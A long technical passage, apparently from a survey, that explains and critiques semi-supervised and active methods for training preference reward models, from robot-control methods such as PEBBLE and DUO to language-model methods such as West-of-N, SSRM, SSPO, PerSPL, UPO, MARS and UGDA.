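In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested both sides of the trade-off using a scripted teacher to answer every question. They trained PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each setting. When the teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, PEBBLE's performance fell by 20%, according to *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025). Label smoothing, which trains the reward model towards a slightly less certain answer than the teacher gave, didn't help.

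On the harder walking task, which uses the four-legged Quadruped, a teacher that called close pairs equal or skipped some questions was more useful than one that always named the true winner. A perfect teacher's answer to a near tie counts as accurate, but it pushes the reward model to separate two segments that are about equally good.

Lee and colleagues also used Quadruped to compare ways of choosing which pairs to label. Uniform sampling picks pairs at random. Uncertainty sampling picks those with the most ensemble disagreement, or those for which a single predictor is closest to 50-50. Coverage sampling picks pairs so that no candidate is very far from a chosen pair. A hybrid method narrows the candidates by uncertainty, then picks a spread-out subset.

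Both forms of uncertainty sampling did better than all the other methods. Coverage sampling took longer to compute than random selection and did no better, possibly because it must select unusual pairs, which are far from everything else, even when the robot is flailing in a way that no sensible policy will repeat.

The uncertain pairs also included more ties, so with 2,000 questions and a teacher that could answer "equal", uncertainty sampling got fewer clear preferences than the other methods. It still produced better policies. A network can learn a lot from an answer of "equal" if it was sure of a winner. If it predicts a winner with probability 0.95, the slope of the loss is 0.45 when the teacher answers "equal" and 0.05 when the teacher confirms the prediction.

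This result is only narrow evidence against diversity. It comes from one robot and one rule for spreading out the choices, and the questions went to a teacher whose answers don't depend on the reward model. When the reward model supplies pseudo-labels, one can't simply switch to the most uncertain pairs, because the model is least able to label them.

### Clustering the questions in DUO

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a way to benefit from diversity in the same setting. It argues that coverage has to be measured in the right space, because trajectories can differ in many ways and still be equally bad. A rule that selects for different states may therefore fill a session with questions about what the paper calls "diverse bad trajectories".

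DUO therefore starts by discarding much of the variety in its buffer. It calculates how likely the current policy would be to take the actions in each stored trajectory, and excludes trajectories whose likelihood is at or below the buffer's average. Among the rest, it is more likely to select those that better match the policy. This is meant to improve the reward model in situations the agent now reaches, because accurate rewards elsewhere do little to help policy training. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* likewise attributes the failure of many sampling strategies to outdated experience.

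The program cuts the chosen trajectories into segments and pairs them at random. It drops every pair for which all three reward models prefer the same segment, and ranks the rest by range, the difference between the highest and lowest predicted probability. A pair with predictions of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 has a range of 0.80, so it ranks well above a pair with predictions of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, which has a range of 0.15. The range suits a small ensemble as a measure of disagreement, because a standard deviation would be calculated from only three numbers.

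DUO clusters the pairs last. It describes each pair by the difference in predicted reward at every step, rather than by the states. The following invented pairs have three steps each.

| Pair | Difference at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.1, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Z | −0.6, 0.0, 0.9 | 0.3 |

All three pairs have the same margin, so a rule based only on confidence would treat them alike. Clustering puts X and Y together because their differences are similar at every step. Z is in its own cluster because one of its segments starts much worse than the other and finishes much better. The teacher sees Z and only one of the other two. In a larger cluster, the program picks the pair closest to the centre. DUO chooses the number of clusters each time with the elbow method, a standard rule of thumb that stops adding clusters once another one no longer improves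 the fit much.

Feng and colleagues concede that this description may miss some features of the trajectories. It treats two behaviours that look nothing alike as the same if the reward model scores them the same, so a mistake in the reward model can hide the pair that would reveal it. Swapping segments A and B also reverses the sign of every difference, so a pair and its mirror image can end up in separate clusters unless the program fixes the order beforehand.

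The experiments compared DUO with PEBBLE, SURF and three later methods on three walking or running tasks and four robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. DUO had the best final performance on most tasks. With 1,000 answers on Quadruped, it came close to an agent trained on the true reward. On Cheetah, with 200 answers each, it did slightly worse than a competitor, QPA. QPA's questions are about the agent's recent behaviour, so it also favours relevant situations, but it has no clustering step. On a door-opening task, all the methods reached about the same final performance, but DUO needed only about 2,760 answers, while the others used nearly all the answers they were allowed.

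Part of DUO's gain comes from timing. Clustering removes similar questions, so DUO asks fewer in each session and its budget lasts longer. More of its questions therefore concern the agent's later, better behaviour. When Feng and colleagues spread the other methods' questions over a similar period on Quadruped, all of those methods improved, though DUO stayed ahead. Removing any one of DUO's components made it worse, so clustering does contribute, but the timing of the teacher's answers may matter as much as the variety of the questions.

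DUO also handled most kinds of imperfect teacher well, but it did somewhat worse than QPA with the teacher that makes random mistakes. A set of questions without near-duplicates may be more vulnerable to such mistakes, because no second answer contradicts a wrong one. That would be the same trade-off between accuracy and diversity, but with human labels. In a small test, a real person who already knew the task answered 150 questions for each of two agents, to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The agent trained with DUO succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. This result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because it comes from one user.

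Variety in the inputs has worked better for language models. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) supplements the usual uncertainty score with a term that favours prompts unlike those already labelled. The method needed about 33% less feedback than random sampling on a preference dataset drawn from Reddit, and about 68% less on one drawn from news articles. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two terms, so some of the saving may come from uncertainty alone. Such variety may be safer with text because an unusual prompt is usually still a request that somebody might make, while an unusual trajectory in a replay buffer often only shows the agent falling in a different way.

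### CUDA and variety among self-labelled pairs

DUO chooses which questions to ask a teacher. *CUDA* (Capturing Uncertainty and Diversity in preference feedback Augmentation; Kang, Jeong and Yun, 2026) applies a similar idea to extra pairs that nobody has to label.

Kang and colleagues argue that earlier augmentation methods, like the ten-segment example, mostly label trajectories with extreme differences because they select by high confidence. The enlarged dataset therefore represents human preferences incompletely. CUDA uses an ensemble to estimate uncertainty and filters the pairs by that estimate. It also sorts candidates into buckets so that the added pairs come from diverse clusters. In tests on offline Meta-World and DMControl datasets, Kang and colleagues report significant improvements over several offline preference-based algorithms and existing augmentation methods.

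Filtering by ensemble disagreement makes sense given their complaint, because a pair with a small gap can pass if the networks agree about it. This filter isn't enough on its own, since near ties can pass too. A general improvement in performance could come from more accurate labels, more varied pairs, or both.

The ten segments give an idea of what buckets can achieve in general. One way to choose 15 pairs is to sort all 45 into three buckets by gap (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and draw five at random from each. The table compares this quota with two other ways of choosing 15 pairs, using the same error-prone reward model as before.

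| Rule | Average number of pairs among the best five | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only gaps of 5 or more | 0 | 2% |
| Five pairs from each group | 2.2 | 10% |
| Random choice | 3.3 | 15% |

The quota falls between the other two in both label accuracy and diversity. It restores some of the comparisons among the best segments but adds a matching share of label errors, so by itself it is only a different point on the same trade-off. It is also a slightly clumsy way to get those comparisons, because most pairs with small gaps include at least one mediocre or bad segment. Grouping pairs by the quality of both segments would select comparisons among the best segments more directly.

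To improve both accuracy and diversity, the program has to find the more reliable labels within each group. Ensemble disagreement might help, but a single disagreement threshold for all the groups would partly undo the quota, because pairs with large gaps pass it most easily. Ranking pairs by disagreement within each group would avoid this, but the groups would still be based on predicted gaps. If the reward model overrates leaning robots, some pairs will be in the wrong group with the wrong label, and the networks may well agree on those labels.

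## Self-labelled pairs for language-model reward models

A reward model for text faces the same trade-off between accurate labels and varied pairs, but new candidates are easier to get. In simulated control, extra pairs usually come from a record of past behaviour. With text, the current policy can generate as many new responses to a prompt as the computing budget allows.

The reward model also usually starts as a pretrained language model, which already represents much of what distinguishes one text from another. But pretraining doesn't teach it which text people prefer. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 picked the better response in only 52% of benchmark pairs before it had trained on any comparisons.

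### West-of-N and SSRM

Two methods from 2024 show how researchers first adapted self-labelling to text. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) samples many responses to a prompt and pairs the best with the worst, as judged by a model trained on human comparisons. That model reads two responses at once and predicts which is better. With 64 responses, comparing every pair would take 2,016 predictions, so the method instead runs a tournament that takes 94, in which winners meet winners and losers meet losers. A new reward model then trains on an equal mix of human-labelled and self-labelled pairs.

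This rule selects pairs with very large score gaps. If the scores of responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses differ by 1.1 on average, while the best and worst of 64 differ by about 4.7. Every prompt still contributes a pair, so the range of prompts does not shrink as it would with a single confidence threshold.

The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts when training starts from half of the available human comparisons. The win rate is how often the summary the reward model scores highest out of 64 beats a single summary from the policy, according to a separate model trained on held-out human comparisons.

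| Training data | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| With self-labelled random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| With best and random responses | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With best and worst responses | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Random pairs made the reward model slightly worse, so the large gaps seem to matter. Pace and colleagues report that West-of-N raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points, compared with about one point from doubling the human data. They think this is partly because the human comparisons often involve responses the policy would be unlikely to write. Another likely reason is that the model that picked the pairs was already 72.5% accurate, so some of the gain may come from using its labels to train a weaker kind of model that scores one response at a time.

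The win rate is also a weak test of whether a reward model can make fine distinctions. The model could do well by picking any of the top few summaries, even if it ranked those few in the wrong order.

Pace and colleagues prove that if the predicted probabilities are within ε of the true ones for every possible pair, the label of the best-worst pair is correct with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε (80% for ε = 0.1) as the number of samples grows. Because the error bound must hold for every pair, one garbled summary with a top score is enough to make ε large and the guarantee useless. Picking the extremes of a large sample tends to select responses that the model badly misjudges. Pace and colleagues acknowledge this risk but saw no sign of it with up to 64 samples.

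Dropping the less confident best-worst pairs improved the results further. Earlier work on the same summaries had found that filtering human-labelled pairs by confidence made results worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that close pairs may be useful when a person labels them, because even a noisy human answer is better evidence of human preferences than the model's own guess.

SSRM, the method of He and colleagues, is closer to SURF. It trains a model on labelled pairs, uses it to label the remaining pairs, and keeps those with a confidence of at least 0.8, where one response is, by the model's estimate, at least four times as likely as the other to be better. The model then trains on the labelled pairs and the pairs it kept, and the cycle runs three times. Each round relabels every unlabelled pair, so later rounds can remove early mistakes.

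The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons.

| Model | Labels used | Before self-training | After three rounds | With all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| Gemma, 2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |

Self-training recovered 88% of the gap to full supervision for Llama and 76% for Gemma. Both figures are high, but He and colleagues chose the labelled fraction for Llama partly because a larger one, such as a quarter of the data, left little room for improvement. The unlabelled pairs came from public preference datasets with the labels hidden. A person or an AI model had already judged one response better in each pair, so the pool may have contained fewer near ties than pairs of freshly sampled responses would.

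The confidence filter admitted about a quarter of Gemma's unlabelled pairs in the first round and 44% in the second. As with SURF, the easy comparisons enter first. Before self-training, Gemma was underconfident, especially at mid-range probabilities, which makes a confidence filter safer than it is for an overconfident model.

A third model, PairRM, was already a reward model, so it trained entirely on its own labels. Its average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, but its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 53.3% to 43.0%. He and colleagues explain that the benchmark's ordinary chat comparisons favour long answers and the difficult ones favour short answers. Self-training may have strengthened PairRM's existing preference for long answers. Its accuracy on safety comparisons rose from 39.8% to 88.9%. This is puzzling, because a model that gets 60% of such pairs wrong should label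 them poorly. Its confident labels may have been much more accurate than the rest.

### SSPO and the threshold for single responses

West-of-N and SSRM both need two responses to each prompt. SSPO (semi-supervised preference optimization), by Lee and colleagues, instead labels single responses as good or bad, so it can use the large question-and-answer datasets that developers already have for teaching language models to follow instructions.

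SSPO scores responses with the language model itself instead of a separate reward model. A response's score is the average log-probability the model gives to its tokens (words or parts of words), multiplied by a constant. SSPO uses the labelled pairs to estimate how the scores of preferred and rejected responses are distributed, then picks the threshold that would misclassify the fewest responses. It labels each unlabelled response as good if its score is above the threshold and bad if it is below, and training pushes that score further from the threshold.

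The method keeps uncertain cases. The loss is much steeper for a response just above the threshold than for one far above it, so the least certain labels have the strongest individual effect. To limit the harm, training starts with only the labelled pairs and gradually gives more weight to the self-labelled responses. With 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 single responses, the weight of the labelled pairs can fall to about 3%.

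A theorem supports the use of a threshold. It assumes that the scores of preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions whose tails shrink at least as fast as a bell curve's. The preferred responses must have the higher mean. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the means for rejected and preferred responses, σ₁ and σ₂ measures of their spread, and n the number of labelled pairs. If some distances t₁ and t₂ satisfy

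μ₁ + t₁ = μ₂ − t₂ and n × (exp(−t₁² / 2σ₁²) + exp(−t₂² / 2σ₂²)) ≤ α,

then with probability at least 1 − α, the threshold μ₁ + t₁ separates all the rejected responses in the labelled set from all the preferred ones.

These conditions are very demanding. With 611 pairs, equal spreads and α = 0.05, each distance must be about 4.5 times the spread, so the two means must be nine spreads apart. If two bell curves are two standard deviations apart, the best threshold misclassifies 16% of responses. So the theorem shows that a threshold works when the scores are already almost perfectly separated. It also covers only the labelled responses, and the single responses come from a different dataset.

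The experiments are more informative. Lee and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferences based on GPT-4's ratings, and added single responses from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a reference answer. SimPO is a variant of DPO, and SSPO uses SimPO's loss on labelled pairs. "Imitation" means ordinary training to reproduce the same UltraChat responses, without distinguishing good ones from bad.

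| Method | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| SimPO with imitation | 25.1% | 27.3% |
| DPO with imitation | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |

SSPO with 611 labelled pairs beat every method that used only labelled pairs, even those with ten times as many. It also beat SPA, in which the language model writes and labels its own pairs, and which scored 18.2% and 19.1%. But most of the improvement came from the extra text, not from the pseudo-labels. With 1% of the labels, imitation alone raised SimPO from 13.2% to 25.1%, and sorting the responses into good and bad added 1.6 points. SSPO scored only 0.2 points higher than DPO plus imitation.

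The results also depend on the language model. With Llama 3 and 1% of the labels, SSPO scored 14.8% and SSRM 14.9%. With 10% of the labels, SSPO scored 20.7% and the next best method 16.7%.

The pseudo-labels may add so little partly because SSPO uses the same threshold for every prompt. Even a mediocre list of European capitals may get a high average log-probability because its words are easy to predict, while a good poem may fall below the threshold because its words are not.

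### Making scores comparable across prompts

The same problem affects any reward model trained only on pairs, because adding 50 to both scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss. In the earlier example from Xu and colleagues, the responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and the responses to another score 1 and 0. A threshold of 50 would label both responses to the first prompt good and both responses to the second bad. The usual test of a reward model can't detect this fault, because it also compares responses only within a prompt.

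PerSPL, their method for individual users, corrects it with a penalty on the square of each labelled pair's average score:

penalty = ((score of preferred response + score of rejected response) / 2)².

In the example, full centring turns both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of zero then sorts all four responses correctly. The penalty leaves the margin free because it applies only to the average. Xu and colleagues also prove that

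loss across prompts ≤ loss within prompts + V / 4,

where V is the variance of the pairs' average scores. The loss across prompts comes from comparing a preferred response to one prompt with a rejected response to another. If all pairs have the same average, comparisons across prompts are on average no harder than those within a prompt.

Some prompts have two good responses, but centring still gives the worse one a negative score, as it does the worse of two terrible responses. A label of "good" therefore means something like "better than a typical alternative for this prompt", which is adequate for ranking but would be misleading as a measure of absolute quality.

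The next step converts scores into probabilities for each user. The program marks each preferred response in the user's labelled pairs 1 and each rejected one 0. Isotonic regression then finds the best-fitting function that never decreases as the score rises. Suppose a user has three labelled pairs with these scores.

| Score | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
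| Fitted probability | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The responses at −0.1 and 0.2 are in the wrong order, so the function assigns both a probability of 0.5, the average of their labels. With a threshold of 0.8, PerSPL labels a new response good if its probability is above 0.8, bad if it is below 0.2, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. The same response can be labelled good for one user and bad for another.

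These probabilities are probably too extreme. The function is fitted to the same comparisons that trained the reward model, and the scores separate preferred from rejected responses better on those comparisons than they would on new text. The samples are also small. If the five highest-scoring responses were all preferred, the function gives a probability of 1, although five out of five is consistent with a true rate as low as 55%.

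### What PerSPL gains from unlabelled responses

The most realistic test used Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask questions and compare chatbots' answers. Xu and colleagues selected 38 active users. Half were "seen" users, who each contributed 25 labelled pairs to the main training. The other half were "unseen" users, and the trained model adapted to each of them using 12 labelled pairs. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also includes results on Reddit summaries, with 100 labelled pairs per seen user and 50 per unseen user.

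| Method | Arena, seen | Arena, unseen | Reddit, seen | Reddit, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model, no further training | 80.3% | 76.9% | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| Best competing method | 81.3% | 78.4% | 70.0% | 69.8% |
| PerSPL | 83.0% | 81.0% | 70.7% | 70.1% |

The lead of 1.7 points for seen users on Chatbot Arena has a 95% interval of 0.1 to 3.5 and amounts to roughly five comparisons in each run. In the first row, a reward model that has no information about these users already gets four out of five Arena comparisons right, which shows how much a good starting point matters. On Reddit, learning from the users' own comparisons matters more, and the pseudo-labels account for the lead over the best competitor. Without the pseudo-labels, PerSPL scored 69.4% for seen users.

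The pseudo-labels helped less with unseen users, for whom the gain was only 0.0 to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.5 to 1.8 points mentioned earlier was for seen users of Reddit and of HelpSteer2, which combines human ratings into the preferences of simulated users.

On HelpSteer2, accuracy varied by only 0.30 points across confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the method is stable. A threshold of 0.5, which effectively removes abstention, gave accuracy 0.19 points lower than the usual 0.6. That would be a substantial part of the pseudo-labels' benefit, since they added only about 0.45 points in total on this dataset, but differences this small could also be chance. A dataset on which the pseudo-labels help more would give a clearer answer.

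PerSPL's lead over MRM, its strongest competitor on HelpSteer2, depended little on the number of labels. The lead stayed between 0.8 and 1.1 points with 50 to 200 labelled pairs per seen user, and grew from 0.8 to 1.3 points when unseen users supplied 50 labelled pairs instead of 10. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pseudo-labels, since the two methods differ in other ways.

PerSPL's lead over MRM also grew with noise, to 5.1 points with 40% of the labels reversed and 6.7 points with 50%. We should be cautious about the last figure. When half the labels are reversed at random, they contain no information about what anyone prefers, so PerSPL's lead can't come from learning more from them. It may come from the design of its reward model, which limits how far it can fit random labels. In a toy task with ten labelled pairs, half of them reversed, SSPO reached 75.7% accuracy,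 which must also have some source other than the labels.

The earlier test with text from unfamiliar language models is easier to interpret because it compares PerSPL with and without pseudo-labels. With mixed pools of text, the gains fell between the two results already given. The gain was 3.1 points when a quarter of the unlabelled responses came from other models, hardly less than with none, 2.1 points at half and 1.2 at three quarters. So a modest amount of unfamiliar text seems harmless, at least when it comes from similar chatbots.

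The reason centring works so well is less clear. On HelpSteer2, centring made the most confident tenth of pseudo-labels about two points more accurate. On Reddit, where it made the largest difference to the value of self-training, a similar measure showed no clear improvement. Perhaps centring helps mainly by keeping the scores on one scale while the model trains on single responses, rather than by making the labels more accurate.

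### Filtering generated pairs by uncertainty

None of these methods measures disagreement. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed UPO, which adds a separate model to measure it, in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*. The language model writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranks them. UPO pairs responses from the upper half of the ranking with responses from the lower half, so six responses give at most nine pairs.

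The additional model, called the estimator, then predicts whether each pair's label is right. It makes ten predictions per pair, each with different random parts of its network switched off. UPO takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the ten predictions. This leaves the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between predictions, as in the three-member ensemble at the start. UPO is more likely to select pairs with less disagreement for the next round of training. The loss is also meant to treat doubtful labels as partly reversed.

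The published selection formula counts a pair as reliable when its ten predictions agree, even if they are all 0.5, which indicates a near tie, or all 0.02, which strongly indicates that the label is wrong. Pairing the upper half of the responses with the lower half removes some near ties, but it can still pair the third-best of six responses with the fourth-best. A confidence threshold on the average prediction would fix both problems.

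The estimator still helped. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 9.1% after ordinary DPO, 10.8% after UPO without the estimator, and 13.0% after full UPO. On the MATH benchmark, the starting model solved 55.8% of the problems. This rose to 56.3% with the full method but fell to 54.7% without the estimator's filtering.

Wang and colleagues also counted the wrong labels in sets of 200 selected pairs. They report that their rule lowered the error rate by more than 20%, 10% and 3%, apparently compared with random pairs, pairs of the best response and a random one, and pairs with the largest margin, respectively. West-of-N uses essentially the largest-margin rule, so measuring disagreement seems to improve on it only slightly.

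The gains also levelled off after one or two rounds. In direct comparisons with the original Zephyr, UPO won 69.9% of the time after one round, 71.5% after two and 70.2% after three. Gemma's accuracy under SSRM hardly changed after the second round.

### How the methods limit their own errors

All five methods normally start from labelled comparisons. In SSPO's UltraFeedback experiments and UPO's chatbot experiments, GPT-4 supplied these labels instead of people. The methods differ in how they handle doubtful labels and in what else they do to prevent mistakes from building up.

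| Method | Self-labelled data that counts | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| West-of-N | The best and worst response to each prompt | Human-labelled pairs make up half of the training data |
| SSRM | Pairs with a confidence of at least 0.8 | Every round relabels the whole pool |
| SSPO | Every single response | Labelled pairs dominate early training |
| PerSPL | Single responses with a clearly high or low probability | The reward model restarts from random weights each round, and each user's labelled pairs calibrate its scores |
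| UPO | Mostly pairs with low disagreement | A separate estimator checks the reward model's labels |

PerSPL's protections look the most thorough. It restarts the reward model, so an old mistake is less likely to persist, because the model would have to learn it again from the pseudo-labels. SSRM also refreshes its labels, but each round continues from the previous model. Restarting takes little compute in PerSPL because it trains only a small layer on top of a fixed language model. Restarting a full 8-billion-parameter model would take much more compute.

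UPO's estimator trains on the same labelled pairs as the reward model and starts from the language model that writes the responses, so it will probably share many of the reward model's systematic mistakes, though it can catch some random ones.

As with the leaning robots, these checks could miss a coincidence in the labelled pairs. If the better answers also happened to be longer, West-of-N would pair long answers with short ones, SSRM would assign high confidence to such pairs, and UPO's ten predictions would agree on them. PerSPL's calibration would not help, because it relies on the same comparisons. A person could reveal the mistake by comparing a good short answer with a poor long one, but none of these methods collects new human comparisons.

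## Adding data where the reward model is unsure

A reward model can learn the most from the pairs it is least sure how to rank. Its own labels for these pairs are also the least reliable, so the labels have to come from another source, such as a person or a stronger model.

Recent methods for language models either reuse existing human labels or generate new ones with another language model. Their results seem to conflict on which data to choose. Some support choosing the cases where the reward model is least certain, while others support choosing pairs with a large gap in quality.

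### Copying the hard pairs

*MARS*, by Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), makes extra versions of human-labelled pairs and makes the most for pairs with small margins. In each round, the reward model scores every labelled pair, and a program divides a fixed budget of new samples among them:

share of a pair = exp(−τ|m|) / (sum of exp(−τ|m|) over all pairs).

Here m is the margin, and the scale τ sets how strongly the rule favours small margins. The table shows how the rule would divide 100 samples among three pairs.

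| Absolute margin | Samples with τ = 1 | Samples with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 39 |
| 1 | 27 | 35 |
| 4 | 1 | 26 |

A small language model then paraphrases both responses in each chosen pair, and the new pairs keep the human label. With two paraphrases of each response plus the originals, there are nine possible pairs, eight of them new. The program retrains the reward model on the enlarged set and recalculates the margins, so a pair that has become easy gets fewer copies in the next round.

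The experiments used 1,000 labelled pairs from each of three public datasets, with a budget of 2,000 samples per round. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the reward model trained with MARS picked the preferred response in 66% of test pairs. Three alternatives scored between 60% and 62%: adding no data, giving every pair the same paraphrasing budget, and West-of-N, which labels its own best and worst responses.

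Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used the reward models to train two small language models, and had a third model judge the answers. MARS won all 12 comparisons, with an average win rate of 53% against uniform augmentation and 55% against West-of-N. But four of the six win rates against uniform augmentation were only 51% or 52%. If each comparison used 500 prompts, chance could move a win rate by about four points in either direction.

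West-of-N was probably at a disadvantage in this test because a reward model trained on 1,000 pairs was right only about 60% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the model that labelled pairs in Pace and colleagues' experiments. So the comparison may mostly show that human labels are better than poor pseudo-labels, not that small gaps are better than large ones.

The size of the gain over uniform augmentation is puzzling, because the experiments set τ to 0.1. With the formula above, a pair needs a margin of 6.9, or a confidence of 0.999, before its share falls to half that of a tie. The allocation is therefore close to uniform, yet Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that confident pairs receive little or no augmentation. Perhaps the code divides the margin by τ, as is usual for a temperature, in which case nearly all the samples would go to near ties.

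### The curvature argument

The theory behind MARS concerns the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the reward model's parameters change. The data determine the parameters more precisely when the loss curves sharply around its minimum, because many different reward models fit the data almost equally well when it is nearly flat there.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy and brevity. Let d be the list of differences between the features of the two responses. The curvature that one pair contributes is

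p × (1 − p) × ddᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability that the first response is better, and ddᵀ is the table of products of every two entries in d. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at a tie and 0.0099 at a probability of 0.99, so a tie contributes about 25 times as much if the feature differences are the same.

The pairs the reward model is most unsure about often aren't the most informative. With a single feature whose weight is 1, the earlier formula m² × P × (1 − P) shows that a difference of 2 contributes about 170 times as much curvature as a difference of 0.1. A near tie between two nearly identical responses therefore adds almost no information.

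The useful near ties are pairs with large differences that cancel out. Suppose one answer is 2 points more accurate and the other is 2 points briefer, and the model gives both features a weight of 1. The margin is zero, and a human label would show which feature matters more. MARS can't distinguish this pair from a pair of near-identical answers, because both pairs have margins at or near zero.

The main theorem deals with this problem by assumption. It compares the average curvature of the human-labelled pairs with that of the enlarged set:

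new curvature ≥ (α + (1 − α) × β × c₁ / c₀) × old curvature.

α is the share of original pairs in the enlarged set. c₀ is the value of p × (1 − p) at the smallest absolute margin among the original pairs, and c₁ is its value at the largest absolute margin among the added pairs. β measures how well the added pairs cover the feature differences found in the original ones.

For example, with 1,000 original pairs with margins of at least 2 and 2,000 added pairs with margins of at most 0.5, c₁ / c₀ is 2.24. If β is 1, the theorem guarantees at least 1.83 times the old curvature. If β is 0.3, the guaranteed factor is only 0.78, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. If the added pairs lack even one kind of difference that occurs in the original data, β is zero.

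The theorem also assumes that every added pair has a smaller margin than every original pair. This can't be literally true, since MARS makes its new pairs by paraphrasing original pairs with small margins. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification.

A bigger limitation is that the label doesn't appear in the curvature formula. Reversing a label changes the slope of the loss but not its curvature, so wrong labels raise the average curvature as much as correct ones. Exact copies of a near tie also raise it, although they contain no new human judgment. The same argument would support letting the reward model label its own near ties. The theorem therefore can't justify MARS by itself, and MARS depends heavily on whether the human labels are right.

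To check the theory, Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted 1,000 pairs into five groups by absolute margin. The low-margin groups had a higher average p × (1 − p), but this follows directly from the formula. They also had more curvature in their flattest direction, which is better evidence because curvature depends on the features as well as the margins. The check used only the final layer of an existing reward model.

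### What a small margin leaves out

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe low-margin pairs as those on which the reward model is most uncertain. But a low margin can mean either that the model lacks relevant data or that the two responses are about equally good, and MARS has no ensemble to distinguish these cases. When the responses are about equally good, the human label is partly arbitrary, and training on eight more versions of the pair reinforces a preference that hardly exists.

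Selecting by absolute margin also gives too few samples to the model's worst mistakes. Suppose a person preferred A, but the reward model scores B higher by 4. With τ = 1, this pair gets about as few samples as a pair that the model ranks correctly with a margin of 4. Yet the slope of its loss has size 0.98, compared with 0.02 for the correctly ranked pair.

Using the signed margin, which is negative when the model contradicts the label, would go too far the other way. If the misranked pair competed with the three pairs in the table at τ = 1, it would get about 98 of 100 samples. It might also be a labelling error. Suppose the reward model's probabilities are well calibrated and people give the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the model prefers B with a probability of 0.95 and the label says A, the chance that the label is wrong is

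0.95 × 0.10 / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.68.

So some caution about such pairs is reasonable, but they would be good ones to show to a second person.

Paraphrasing multiplies any wrong label. If each response has two paraphrases, one wrong label becomes nine wrong pairs. People tend to make more mistakes on close pairs, which MARS copies most. The paraphraser may also change which response is better, and in a close pair, losing one detail might be enough.

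A revised version of *MARS* (2026) still prioritizes low-margin pairs but adds a second step that uses semantic distance to increase the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses. This may help with near-identical responses, whose low curvature the margin alone can't reveal. But a small margin still doesn't measure disagreement, and no one rechecks the inherited label. The revised paper says the method targets pairs that the model is likely to misrank, but selecting margins near zero would still miss confident mistakes.

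Another option is to emphasise hard pairs without creating new ones. *APLOT* (2025) changes the loss so that the reward model has to score the preferred response above the other by a target margin. The margin varies with how similar the two responses are in meaning and how far apart the model currently scores them. This avoids paraphrasing errors, but a wrong label on a hard pair would still gain influence over training.

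### UGDA and new scores for doubtful responses

As a policy trains, its responses gradually become less like those in the labelled pairs, so the reward model becomes less reliable on them. *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with UGDA, a method that uses an ensemble and gets new labels.

1. An ensemble of three reward models scores every response the policy writes during training, and the policy trains on the average score.
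2. The program keeps the half of the responses on which the three scores vary most.
3. From these, it keeps the half with the most influence, which leaves a quarter of all the responses.
4. GPT-4 scores each remaining response from 1 to 5.
5. The reward models train to match these scores, and the policy then trains further with the improved reward models.

Influence is an estimate of how much training on one response would help with a set of reference responses. For a small training step of size η,

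change in reference loss ≈ −η × (gradient on the new response · gradient on the reference responses).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that fits the new response also lowers the loss on the reference set. UGDA adds up a normalised measure of this similarity over several stages of training. This is more selective than using ensemble disagreement alone, since the reward models may also disagree about strange responses that don't matter for the task.

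GPT-4 scores single responses, so UGDA produces no preference pairs. The program converts each score to the reward model's range. For instance, a 3 becomes the 60th percentile of the scores that the reward model has given, and a 5 becomes its highest score. The conversion is slightly crude, because one unusually high score from the reward model can set the target for every response that GPT-4 rates 5.

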